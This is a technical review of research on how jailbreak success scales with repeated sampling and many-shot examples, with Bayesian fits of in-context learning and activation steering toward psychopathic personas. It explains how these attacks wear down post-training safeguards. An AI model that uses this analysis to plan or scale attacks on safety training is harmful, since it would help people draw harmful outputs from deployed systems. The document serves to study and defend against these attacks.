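The power law in repeated sampling should be surprising. If a request has a fixed chance p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted the data of Hughes and colleagues separately for each request. They found that each request followed an exponential and only the average over requests followed a power law.

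The reason is that requests differ enormously in difficulty. Write the failure rate of one request after n attempts as e^(−λn), where λ is large for an easy request and close to zero for a hard one. Now suppose that, near zero, the density of requests with a given λ is proportional to λ^(β−1). The average failure rate is then proportional to

∫ λ^(β−1) e^(−λn) dλ

with λ running from zero to infinity. Substituting u = λn takes all the n's outside the integral and leaves

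n^(−β) ∫ u^(β−1) e^(−u) du

The remaining integral is a constant, so the average falls as n^(−β). Intuitively, the requests that have failed on all n attempts are mostly those with λ below about 1/n, and the share of requests that hard is proportional to n^(−β). Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a β of 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which means that making ten times as many attempts cuts the remaining failures by about half.

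Three groups of requests are enough to see the effect. Let the groups be of equal size, with rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01:

| Attempts | Failure, rate 1 | Failure, rate 0.1 | Failure, rate 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |

Between 1 and 100 attempts, the average falls far more slowly than the exponentials that make it up, because as each faster group nears zero, a slower one makes up most of what remains. The decline isn't a true power law, since it steepens from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 3.5. A true power law would need an endless series of slower groups, each smaller than the last by a constant factor. With only three groups, the average falls exponentially once only the slowest remains.

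Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, independent attempts give a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success probabilities across requests follows a power law with exponent b − 1 near zero. The exponent therefore describes how difficulty is distributed across a set of requests for a particular model, not learning by the model. They found the same pattern outside jailbreaking, when small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems thousands of times each.

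Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception that supports the explanation. Average success against it rose faster than any power law. Success on each request still followed an exponential, as with the other models, but every request succeeded within the 10,000 attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average. A small weakness in the jailbreak data is that the attempts were not strictly independent, because sampling stopped at the first success and ran in batches of 60. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as a minor correction.

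The spread of difficulty can also be used for prediction, which is a better test than explaining an existing curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 samples to estimate how success chances vary, then used that estimate to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method.

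### Whether there is a power law at all

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that even the average only looks like a power law. The study attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with 400 harmful requests, trying up to 10,000 random variations of each request on two of the models. It measured the slope of the curve at each point instead of fitting one line to all the data. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of settling. Each stretch of the curve looks roughly straight on its own, but a line fitted to the first 100 attempts poorly predicted the results at 10,000. A distribution of difficulty with a thinner tail of very hard requests predicted the change in exponent, and it also predicted results beyond the fitted range better than the distribution Feng and colleagues used.

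Eventually the curve bent downwards and became exponential, and researchers disagree about why. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, had already reported a change from polynomial to exponential growth when they added an adversarial string to the requests. They argue that the result depends on the safest requests. Failures to get an unsafe reply fall polynomially if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, but eventually fall exponentially if the attack is strong enough to give every request at least some minimum chance of an unsafe reply.

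Biroli's explanation is the size of the test set. The average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials, and after enough attempts only the hardest request contributes anything, as in the last row of the three-group table. When Biroli recomputed the curve for random subsets of the requests, the break came later in the larger subsets. That is good evidence for a finite-size effect in Biroli's own data. It doesn't rule out the change that Halder and colleagues describe, because a strong attack could also remove the nearly safe requests from the population as a whole. (Absolute success rates in Biroli's study are unreliable, since people agreed with only 14% of the main automated judge's verdicts of harm on one model. But the exponent also drifted under a stricter judge, whose verdicts held up 79% of the time.)

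For many-shot jailbreaking, a straight line over a limited range is weak evidence even of a power law. Anil and colleagues used at most 256 examples, and a slowly bending curve could easily look straight over that range.

### Could averaging explain the many-shot curves?

The derivation carries over to many-shot prompts with one change. Hughes and colleagues took the logarithm of an average success rate, whereas Anil and colleagues averaged the NLLs. Beyond the crossover, a two-character updater's NLL for one request decays exponentially with the number of shots, so the average over very unequal requests can also follow a power law.

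But the requests have to be unequal in the right way. If they differed only in their prior odds, each curve would shift sideways and keep its final rate of decay. Suppose the prior odds in the worked example ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. The crossovers would then fall anywhere between about 6 and 28 examples, and the average would decline gradually over that range, but soon afterwards it would drop exponentially like the rest. A long power law needs requests on which each example carries very different weight, including some on which the examples have hardly any effect. (Prior odds spread over an absurdly wide range would also work.)

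That may be true of the malicious requests, which vary widely, but it is harder to believe of the psychopathy questions, which are all similar. Repeated sampling shows that averaging can turn exponentials into a power law, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did so in the many-shot data.

### A power law from one attention head

Anil and colleagues offer a different explanation, and it needs neither unequal requests nor Bayes' rule. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all chat models, contain components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head does this by taking a weighted average over the earlier tokens. In the toy model, one such head does all the learning from examples, in three steps:

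1. Early layers compress each example into a vector (a list of numbers) stored at the example's last token. In a prompt that pairs objects with their colours, such as banana and yellow, the vector would hold whatever the network has extracted from that pair.
2. The attention head gives every example equal weight and averages the vectors. After n examples its output is hₙ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n.
3. The remaining layers combine hₙ with the final question to produce an answer. The examples affect that answer only through hₙ.

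With more and more examples, hₙ settles towards v, the average over all possible examples. An average of n random draws typically misses its target by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so we might expect the success rate to approach its limit at that speed. It approaches faster. A small miss in one direction raises the chance of a harmful answer about as much as an equal miss in the opposite direction lowers it, and over many random prompts these effects cancel. What survives depends on the square of the miss, which is proportional to 1/n:

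expected success rate = limit + c/n + smaller terms

The constant c depends on how varied the examples are and on how sharply the later layers' output curves as hₙ changes. If the limit is above zero, the gap between the NLL and its own limit also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with exponent 1.

The toy model contains another source of the same power law. Attention heads usually give some weight to the marker at the start of a prompt. If the marker gets as much weight as one example, its share is 1/(n + 1), which is a half after one example and a hundredth after 99. Any default it contributes therefore fades as the prompt grows, again in proportion to 1/n. On a graph, this would look much like a strong prior belief giving way to evidence, even though the head is only averaging.

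The mathematics is the same whether the vectors represent the relation between a fruit and its colour, the fact that an answer complied, or the temperament of the person answering. So the toy model is compatible with character inference but does not depend on it.

This mechanism is an incomplete account of real models. It gives an exponent of 1 for every model and task, whereas Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models. It also assumes that a single attention head produces the whole effect and attends equally to every example. Anil and colleagues present the mechanism as a prototype and leave it to others to look for it inside a real model.

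### Measurements that could tell them apart

Psychologists have had the same trouble with human learning. People get faster at a task with practice, and the standard description of this was long a power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* recounts how Heathcote and colleagues reanalysed 40 data sets covering 475 people and found that an exponential fitted more than 80% of the individual curves better, while averaging favoured the power law. In the paper's own forgetting data, the power function's error for individuals was on average 31% larger than the exponential's, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers fitted a single curve to everyone's data. Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, call the power law an artifact of averaging.

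The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to keep one final request fixed, add examples, and plot its NLL alone. The explanations make different predictions for that curve:

| Explanation | NLL for a single request | Average over requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two characters, every example counts equally | Straight fall, then exponential | A power law only if examples count very unequally across requests |
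| Two characters, the nth example adds about α/n | Power law beyond the crossover | Power law |
| One attention head averages the examples | Approaches a limit as 1/n | Approaches a limit as 1/n |

Researchers would need to repeat this with many draws of examples and examine the draws both separately and together, since averaging over draws could distort the curve in the same way. Even the curve from one draw may not follow a single power law. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, studied 25,280 curves from people practising cognitive tasks and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted better than a single one, with a brief dip in performance at each join. A model that suddenly picked up what its examples had in common might produce a similar break.

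No many-shot study appears to have published curves for single requests. The data probably already exist, because researchers must compute the NLL for each request before they can average it.

A researcher could also test how the model responds to contrary evidence by inserting one refusal after either ten or a hundred harmful examples. If every example counts equally, the refusal lowers the log odds by the same amount in both places. The attention head averages the refusal with 10 other vectors in the short prompt and 100 in the long one, so the refusal shifts the average about one-ninth as much in the long prompt. An updater that discounts later evidence would also respond less to the later refusal, so the researcher would still need the single-request curves to distinguish it from the attention head.

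## Fitting Bayes' rule to the curves: toy models and Llama

If a chat model updates on its examples as Bayes' rule prescribes, a formula derived from the rule should fit its learning curve, and the fitted numbers should be interpretable. One of them would be the prior, so a researcher could fit the formula before and after safety training to see whether anything besides the prior had changed. Arora and colleagues tried this, first on small models whose training data they had designed, then on chat models from Google and Meta.

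### Deriving the law

Suppose a model has several hypotheses about where the examples in its prompt come from. Arora and colleagues call these tasks. Task m has a prior probability ρₘ and gives each example a probability Pₘ. If the examples are independent, the probability of n of them under task m is Pₘ^n, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(task m | n examples) = ρₘ Pₘ^n / Σ ρⱼ Pⱼ^n

The model predicts the next example by averaging the tasks' predictions, weighted by this posterior. That multiplies each term on top by one more Pₘ:

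p(next example | n examples) = Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(n+1) / Σ ρₘ Pₘ^n

The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, so Pₘ stands for the probability of a typical one.

To keep the number of adjustable parameters close to that of a power law, Arora and colleagues divide the tasks into two groups: the task that the examples really come from (ρ⁺ and P⁺) and all the others (ρ⁻ and P⁻). They also multiply n by a coefficient K, the efficiency of learning from examples. (It has nothing to do with the K in the power law, which was a floor.) The final law is

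p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

This is an S-shaped curve. If ρ⁺ is small, it starts near P⁻. It levels off at P⁺, and it is halfway between the two when

n = log(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / [K log(P⁺/P⁻)]

Arora and colleagues add K because a model reads token by token, so one example may involve several updates, and because some examples are more informative than others. Lowering K also stretches the curve, as weaker examples do, whereas lowering the prior only shifts it. Suppose a callous answer has a probability of 0.9 under the callous task and 0.1 under the others, and the prior odds are 1 to 1000. Each example is then nine times as likely under the callous task, and with K at 1, just over three examples would make the odds even. The psychopathy questions took far more. Setting K to 0.1 moves the halfway point to 31 examples without changing the curve's floor or ceiling.

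A strict Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would have a coefficient K of exactly 1. A K of 0.1 means that ten examples count as much as one independent example, which Bayes' rule allows only if the examples largely repeat each other. Including K lets the law fit real models, but it also makes a good fit weaker evidence that the models follow Bayes' rule.

### Five sources with a known prior

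Arora and colleagues trained small networks, with 8 to 114 million parameters, on an artificial dataset called GINC. Each document in it comes from one of five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that step between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The five sources are equally common, so the true prior for each is one fifth. The researchers then showed each network a series of short sequences from a single source and measured the probability it gave to the correct last symbol of each sequence. The two smallest networks did not learn from these examples at all.

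The fitted parameters made sense for the rest. The priors were noisy but roughly equal, and K rose with example length, as expected if longer examples are more informative.

Arora and colleagues compared the law with alternatives by dividing each law's typical error by the average probability, so a score of 0.05 means a typical error of about 5% of that average. One alternative was a logistic law, which levels off at both ends when plotted against the logarithm of n.

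| Law | Error, fitted to the whole curve | Error, forecasting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |

All four laws describe a complete curve equally well. The Bayesian law is best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, which a developer would want to do after testing only a few examples. But this advantage depends on how much of the curve is available and how the tasks are grouped. With only the first 10% of the curve, the power law did slightly better on average (0.042 against 0.044). A different grouping with the same number of parameters scored 0.060, hardly better than the power law, and a version with no grouping scored 0.182, presumably because its many parameters made it overfit.

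### Retraining the small models

Arora and colleagues then imitated safety training by teaching the networks to favour one of the five sources. They used two methods.

The first was ordinary fine-tuning on documents from the favoured source alone. Arora and colleagues summarise that light fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but not the networks' knowledge of each source, meaning the per-example probabilities. Their detailed results fit this summary best in the smaller networks. The prior changed abruptly once the amount of training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger networks. The per-example probabilities for the neglected sources also changed, at about the same amount of training in networks of every size, so in larger networks they changed before the prior did.

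The second method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers also use on real chat models. DPO trains a network on pairs of texts to widen the gap between the probability of the preferred text and that of the other. Here the preferred text came from the favoured source and the other from one of the remaining four. DPO lowered the per-example probabilities for all five sources, including the favoured one. This is a known weakness of DPO, which rewards a wider gap even if both probabilities fall.

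The parameters are also harder to trust after heavy retraining, because every law fitted worse. For ordinary fine-tuning, the Bayesian law's error rose from about 0.03 after the least training to 0.11 after the most. A prior estimated from a badly fitting curve may not correspond to anything in the network.

### Seven chat models

Arora and colleagues tested three real models from Google's Gemma family and four from Meta's Llama 3 family. All were post-trained, and they ranged from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The prompts contained up to about 8,000 tokens of examples from six tests. Anil and colleagues had also used five of these in some form: the CREAK and LogiQA question sets, and yes/no questions on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The sixth was a jailbreak test built from HarmBench requests, with answers written by a model that had no safety training. To avoid judging whole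 replies, Arora and colleagues measured only the probability of a stock opening phrase that all the harmful answers shared.

Averaged over all models and tests, the errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the plain power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic law's small lead over the Bayesian law was.

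The errors behind these averages differed greatly between tests. The Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.01 to 0.11 on the personality questions and from 0.19 to 1.21 on the jailbreak test. At worst, the typical error on the jailbreak test was larger than the average probability the law was meant to describe. The Bayesian law's average lead over the power law comes entirely from one case, the jailbreak test on Gemma 7B. The evidence that a Bayesian curve describes jailbreaks is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it describes answers to personality questions.

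Arora and colleagues draw one conclusion about mechanism from the comparison. They reject the toy model with a single attention head, which predicts no flat stretch at the start, because the laws that level off at both ends fitted real models better than the plain power law. The personality tests on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, support this conclusion. For psychopathy, the power law's error was about twice that of the other three laws.

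The logistic law's success is evidence mainly against updating in which every example has the same weight, not against updating in general. With many examples, the law's curve falls towards its floor as a power law, and an updater's curve would do the same if the nth example added about α/n to the log odds.

### Llama before and after post-training

The comparison most relevant to the Assistant is between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the Bayesian fits, post-training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour on the jailbreak test and all three personality tests. With enough examples, the posterior still rose until it levelled off, and the unsafe behaviour came back. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that real-world post-training "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". They suggest that post-training uses too little computation,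 relative to the original training, to do more than change the prior.

This is roughly what we would expect from the persona selection model. If post-training selects the Assistant from a range of characters, it should lower the prior probability of the others but leave them otherwise unchanged. A callous character would still answer callously, and evidence that this character is speaking would count for as much as before.

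However, the other fitted parameters changed too:

| Test | P⁺, base | P⁺, post-trained | K, base | K, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (HarmBench) | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Personality (range over three tests) | 0.53–0.63 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.11–0.16 | 0.03–0.07 |
| CREAK | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| LogiQA | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.54 |

On the jailbreak test, post-training changed more than the prior. It also more than halved P⁺, the level the curve approaches as examples accumulate. Under the law, this is a loss of task knowledge. A developer would welcome it, since a lower ceiling limits even an attacker with unlimited examples. But the drop may simply mean that the post-trained model's compliant character uses the stock phrase less often.

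On the personality tests P⁺ rose to nearly 1, so with enough examples the post-trained model ended up more consistently callous than the base model did. It also ended up more consistently kind when the examples were kind. The base model barely learned these tests. Its 0.6 on yes/no questions is not far from guessing, and its 0.23 on LogiQA, which has four options, is no better than guessing. A nearly flat curve says little about where a prior started, so the drop in the prior on these tests is uncertain as well. (K is hard to interpret by itself, because the weight of an example is K multiplied by log(P⁺/P⁻). A 46-fold change on LogiQA suggests that the fit could not pin it down.)

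On the personality questions, the examples overcame post-training almost completely, and this result doesn't depend on the fit. It is enough to support the idea that post-training leaves other characters available, but not the stronger claim that it leaves them untouched.

### Why a task need not be a character

A task in this law is anything that assigns probabilities to examples, like a component of Wolf and colleagues' mixture. The law describes how networks infer the five sources in GINC, which are random processes with no speaker, traits or goals. A good fit on the psychopathy questions therefore can't show that the model has inferred a psychopath.

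The jailbreak test is the hardest to interpret in terms of character. Every harmful answer began with the same few words, so a model that had only learned to repeat them would score as well as one that had inferred a character willing to help with harmful requests. To distinguish the two, we would need to test whether examples of one bad behavior make other bad behaviors more likely.

### The dispute over Bayes' rule

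Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because other laws fit equally well. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues use a test that doesn't depend on the shape of a learning curve. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and puts the chance of heads at 60%. A researcher has the model generate the next 25 flips, adds them to its prompt, and asks for its estimate again. The generated flips contain no information about the real coin, so although they may push the estimate up or down in a single run, the average over many runs should stay at 60%. Any Bayesian learner that regards the order of the flips as irrelevant must have this property, called the martingale property. If the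 average drifts, the model is learning from data it has made up, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models, though not every model on every kind of data. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when they wrote 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they wrote 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data described invented patients with a symptom and a disease. A further test checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank as fast as a Bayesian's would as the number of observed flips grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

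Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the Bayesian hypothesis. They also acknowledge that small, artificial datasets are far from normal use, and that even a slight chance of error at each step adds up over many steps.

Character inference requires only that evidence about the speaker accumulate and change what the model writes, and a model could do both without following Bayes' rule exactly. Moreover, the attacker supplies the examples in a many-shot prompt, so the model isn't learning from text it generated itself. The failures are a bigger problem for interpreting the fitted parameters. If the model isn't following Bayes' rule, a fitted prior of one in a thousand is a convenient description of a curve, and the model may not contain any such number.

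Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They also used coin flips, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, but supplied all the flips themselves. The models started with a poor prior that favoured heads. Telling a base model that the coin was biased hardly helped, and it kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Showing it flips worked much better, and its estimates then moved roughly as a Bayesian's would. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the prior rather than the updating. They describe the models' behaviour and don't claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

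However, their closest fit came from a version of Bayes' rule in which older flips gradually lose weight. Each new flip multiplies the weight of every earlier one by γ. When they changed the coin from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 flips, this version explained the models' estimates, almost perfectly in some cases, while standard updating did not. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the post-trained version. It dropped similarly after post-training in Gemma 2 2B but rose in Mistral 7B.

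If older flips count for less, their order matters, and the model is not doing standard Bayesian inference about a fixed coin. The two papers agree on this more than their titles suggest. With γ at 0.88, all the flips together never count for more than about eight recent ones, and with γ at 0.47, no more than about two. Discounting this steep can't explain a jailbreak that is still gaining strength after a hundred examples. The change of coin may have led the models to discount older flips, since an observer who suspects a change should give more weight to recent ones. But if chat models discounted old evidence this steeply in conversation, a few well-behaved turns would undo a long run of bad ones, contrary to the prediction that earlier evidence persists.

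### Tests since then

Later work has not settled the dispute. Like Falck and colleagues, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) finds no consistent evidence that language models make coherent Bayesian predictions in practice. A theoretical paper, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), argues that a model is limited on a new task by its uncertainty about which task it faces. Arora and colleagues had already pointed out that proofs of this kind concern toy models far simpler than natural language.

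*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the failures Falck and colleagues found may be temporary in ordinary use. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it, so the model may still violate the property after the drift stops.

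In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found a different problem. On coin flips, the models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models updated too little, and larger ones often updated too much, becoming nearly certain when the evidence justified only a moderate estimate.

In another of their tests, a model saw up to 50 film ratings from a user of one of four types. It had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. The law of Arora and colleagues assumes that it would, because in the law examples affect the next prediction only by changing the posterior over tasks. Character inference needs the same link. A model might recognise from its prompt what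 sort of assistant is speaking and still not write as that assistant would. (The comparison is a little harsh on the models. They saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the ideal Bayesian had the full distribution of ratings.)

The most direct recent test on jailbreaks comes from Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They assume a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and derive the same S-shaped curve for the probability of a harmful reply. They tested it on seven models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with up to 12 harmful examples. With text attacks, success rose from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5, so examples still have an effect on models newer than those of 2024.

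Varied examples also worked better than similar ones. With the number of examples fixed, drawing them from eight categories of harm instead of one raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 26% to 42%. This fits the point that near-copies add little evidence. But a model that copied patterns would show the same effect, since a wider range of examples is more likely to include one close to the final request.

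The shape of the curves fits the theory less well. If a strong prior protects the model and each example weighs the same, the first few examples should have little effect and later ones more. But Zhang and colleagues found that, for every model and every type of attack, the first four examples raised the success rate more than the next four or the four after that. Averaging over requests of different difficulty could hide a slow start. A weak prior could also explain the pattern, and the models already gave harmful replies to between 11% and 42% of the attacks with no examples.

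## Examples and steering as one change of belief

A prior estimated from a learning curve can only be as accurate as the formula used to estimate it. A more demanding test is to change the prior directly, keep the examples the same, and see whether the curve moves as Bayes' rule predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues try this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by steering the model, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. If steering sets the prior and examples supply the evidence, their effects on the log odds should add together.

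### How steering works

A transformer processes text in layers. At every token, each layer produces activations, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. To find a direction for psychopathy, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues had the model read questions followed by one-word answers. One set had the answers a psychopath would give, and the other had the opposite answers. They recorded the activations of one layer at the last token, averaged them within each set, and subtracted:

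d = average with psychopathic answers − average with opposite answers

Whatever the two sets share, such as the format of the questions, cancels out, leaving a direction d from the model's usual answers towards the psychopathic ones. Steering adds m times d to that layer's activations while the model processes a prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The steering strength is m, and a negative m pushes the model away from the trait.

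Steering usually works in only one layer or a few. The best layer was 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, 14 in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and 20 in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

Steering should shift the log odds by a fixed amount if models represent traits linearly, a common assumption in this kind of research. Suppose the rest of the network computes the log odds of psychopathy as a weighted sum of the activations v, written w·v. Steering adds m·d to the activations, which changes the sum to w·v + m(w·d). The extra term is proportional to m and the same for every prompt. In Bayes' rule, the part of the log odds that doesn't depend on the evidence is the prior, so Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues interpret steering as a change of prior.

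### The formula and the crossover point

Their model of behaviour is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and b is the log of the prior odds without steering. The constant a converts steering strength into log odds, and γ sets how much evidence the examples carry. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each example adds than the one before. If α is zero, every example adds γ, as in the two-character arithmetic.

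The crossover point N\* is the number of examples at which the model is as likely to answer in character as not. The log odds are then zero, and solving for N gives

N\* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With b = −4 (a prior probability of 1.8%), γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and a = 1, the evidence after N examples is half the square root of N. Without steering, reaching even odds requires 4 units of log odds from the examples, which takes 64 of them. A push of +1 reduces the requirement to 3 units, which takes 36 examples, and a push of −1 raises it to 5, which takes 100.

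| Examples | Steering −1 | No steering | Steering +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 12% | 27% |
| 36 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 64 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 100 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 256 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The same push has a large effect in the middle of the table and hardly any visible effect at either end. A slight change in steering or in the number of examples can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour near the crossover, which is why Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues consider the formula relevant to safety.

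The discount also makes a low prior more valuable as a defence. Without the discount, doubling the log odds against the compliant character doubles the number of examples an attacker needs, from 17 to 34. With α at 0.5, it quadruples the number, from 64 to 256.

### What the experiments found

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues used five sets of a thousand yes/no questions. Three covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, as in the 2024 work on many-shot jailbreaking, and two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement. Half of the statements in each set fit the persona, so a model that always said yes would match it only half the time.

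The prompts contained up to 128 examples, laid out as exchanges between a user and an assistant. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, the researchers drew 100 random prompts and averaged the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α separately for each question set and model, using 725 of these averages from 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts.

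The learning curves were S-shaped, and steering towards the persona moved them to the left while steering away from it moved them to the right. To check the formula, the researchers left out a few steering strengths at a time, fitted the rest, and predicted what they had left out. They did the same with other models:

| Model | Correlation, probability of answer | Correlation, crossover point |
|---|---|---|
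| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Llama 3.1 70B also gave a correlation of 0.98 for the answers. It took on the personas after only a few examples, in line with the earlier finding that larger models in one family needed fewer. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science or music.

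These correlations are high, but the test is easier than it sounds. Most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so when the researchers left one out of the fit, they usually still had nearby values on both sides. They never left out the longer prompts. The results therefore show that the formula can fill gaps between tested values, but not that it can predict a crossover at a hundred examples from the first ten, which a developer worried about jailbreaks would need. Many of the averages were also close to 100%, where predictions are easy to get right.

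### Why a sum is better evidence than a curve

Four different laws fitted the curves of Arora and colleagues about equally well, so a good fit to one more set of curves would add little evidence. The steering result is stronger evidence because the formula fits all 29 steering strengths with four numbers, while a separate S-curve for each strength, with its own start, steepness and ceiling, would take 87. The formula requires all 29 curves to be the same curve, shifted up or down in log odds in proportion to the steering strength.

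Treating steering as a change in the prior, b, predicted the data well. Such a change shifts the log odds by the same amount at every prompt length. Because the model was under steering while it read the examples, steering might instead have changed how much each example counted, which would be a change in γ. Steering would then have had no effect on a prompt without examples and a growing effect as examples accumulated. Curves from Llama before and after post-training could not distinguish these two possibilities, because several fitted numbers changed at once.

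However, the effects might add even if the network infers nothing, simply because of how a transformer computes its output. It computes the scores for "Yes" and "No" as weighted sums of its last activations, and the difference between the two scores is the log odds. If examples and steering each contribute to the activations, and later layers leave both contributions mostly unchanged, their effects on the log odds will add.

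This can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so about twenty remain after the steered one. The same steering also has to favour "Yes" for one statement and "No" for another, so a direction that merely favoured one of the two words would not work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that examples and steering act on something shared that depends on the statement's meaning. Calling it a belief, or a posterior probability, requires a further inference.

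### Where the discount comes from

The exponent α comes from an assumed power law, not from Bayes' rule. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues start from an ordinary Bayesian updater, for which the evidence should grow in proportion to N because every example agrees with the persona and disagrees with the alternative. They then multiply that evidence by a discount factor. To calculate the factor, they assume that the NLL of the nth example falls as A/n^α, the power law of the 2024 measurements. The sum over N examples is roughly AN^(1−α)/(1−α). Dividing this by the ordinary updater's N gives a discount factor of γN^(−α), where γ = A/(1−α). The evidence is then N × γN^(−α), or γN^(1−α).

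They took this derivation from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, where N was the length of training. That study followed small transformers as they learned either to memorise the tasks in their training data or to apply a more general method. A network's loss usually falls as a power law during training, so it was reasonable to assume that evidence for one method over the other builds up at a slowing rate. That argument is about training, and it does not imply that the hundredth example in a finished model's prompt should count for less than the tenth.

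An ideal updater would not apply the discount if the examples were independent. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) calculated this updater's behavior on an arithmetic task where only some of the examples help to identify the rule. Over 2,000 random prompts, the evidence grew in proportion to the number of examples. In one setting, the average probability of the wrong rules fell from 0.503 after one example to about one in a hundred million after 64.

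The discount would be justified if the examples were largely redundant, as a hundred callous statements might be. In that case, α should shrink when the examples are more varied, which would be easy to test.

The discount may also come partly from averaging, since Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues say that their formula fits averages better than raw data. If questions have different crossover points, fitting the average could produce a discount even if every example counted fully.

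Neither explanation covers the results of Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Same Answer, Different Future*, because they used coin flips, which are independent. They showed models a record of flips, added new ones, and worked out how many new flips the old record was worth. For Llama 3.1 8B, a record of 64 flips was worth only 17 new ones, hardly more than a record of 32 was. So this model, which was used for most of the belief dynamics results, does seem to undercount a long run of evidence. But for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, the record was worth about a third of its length whether it contained 8 flips or 64, so the model did not undercount long records more heavily than short ones.

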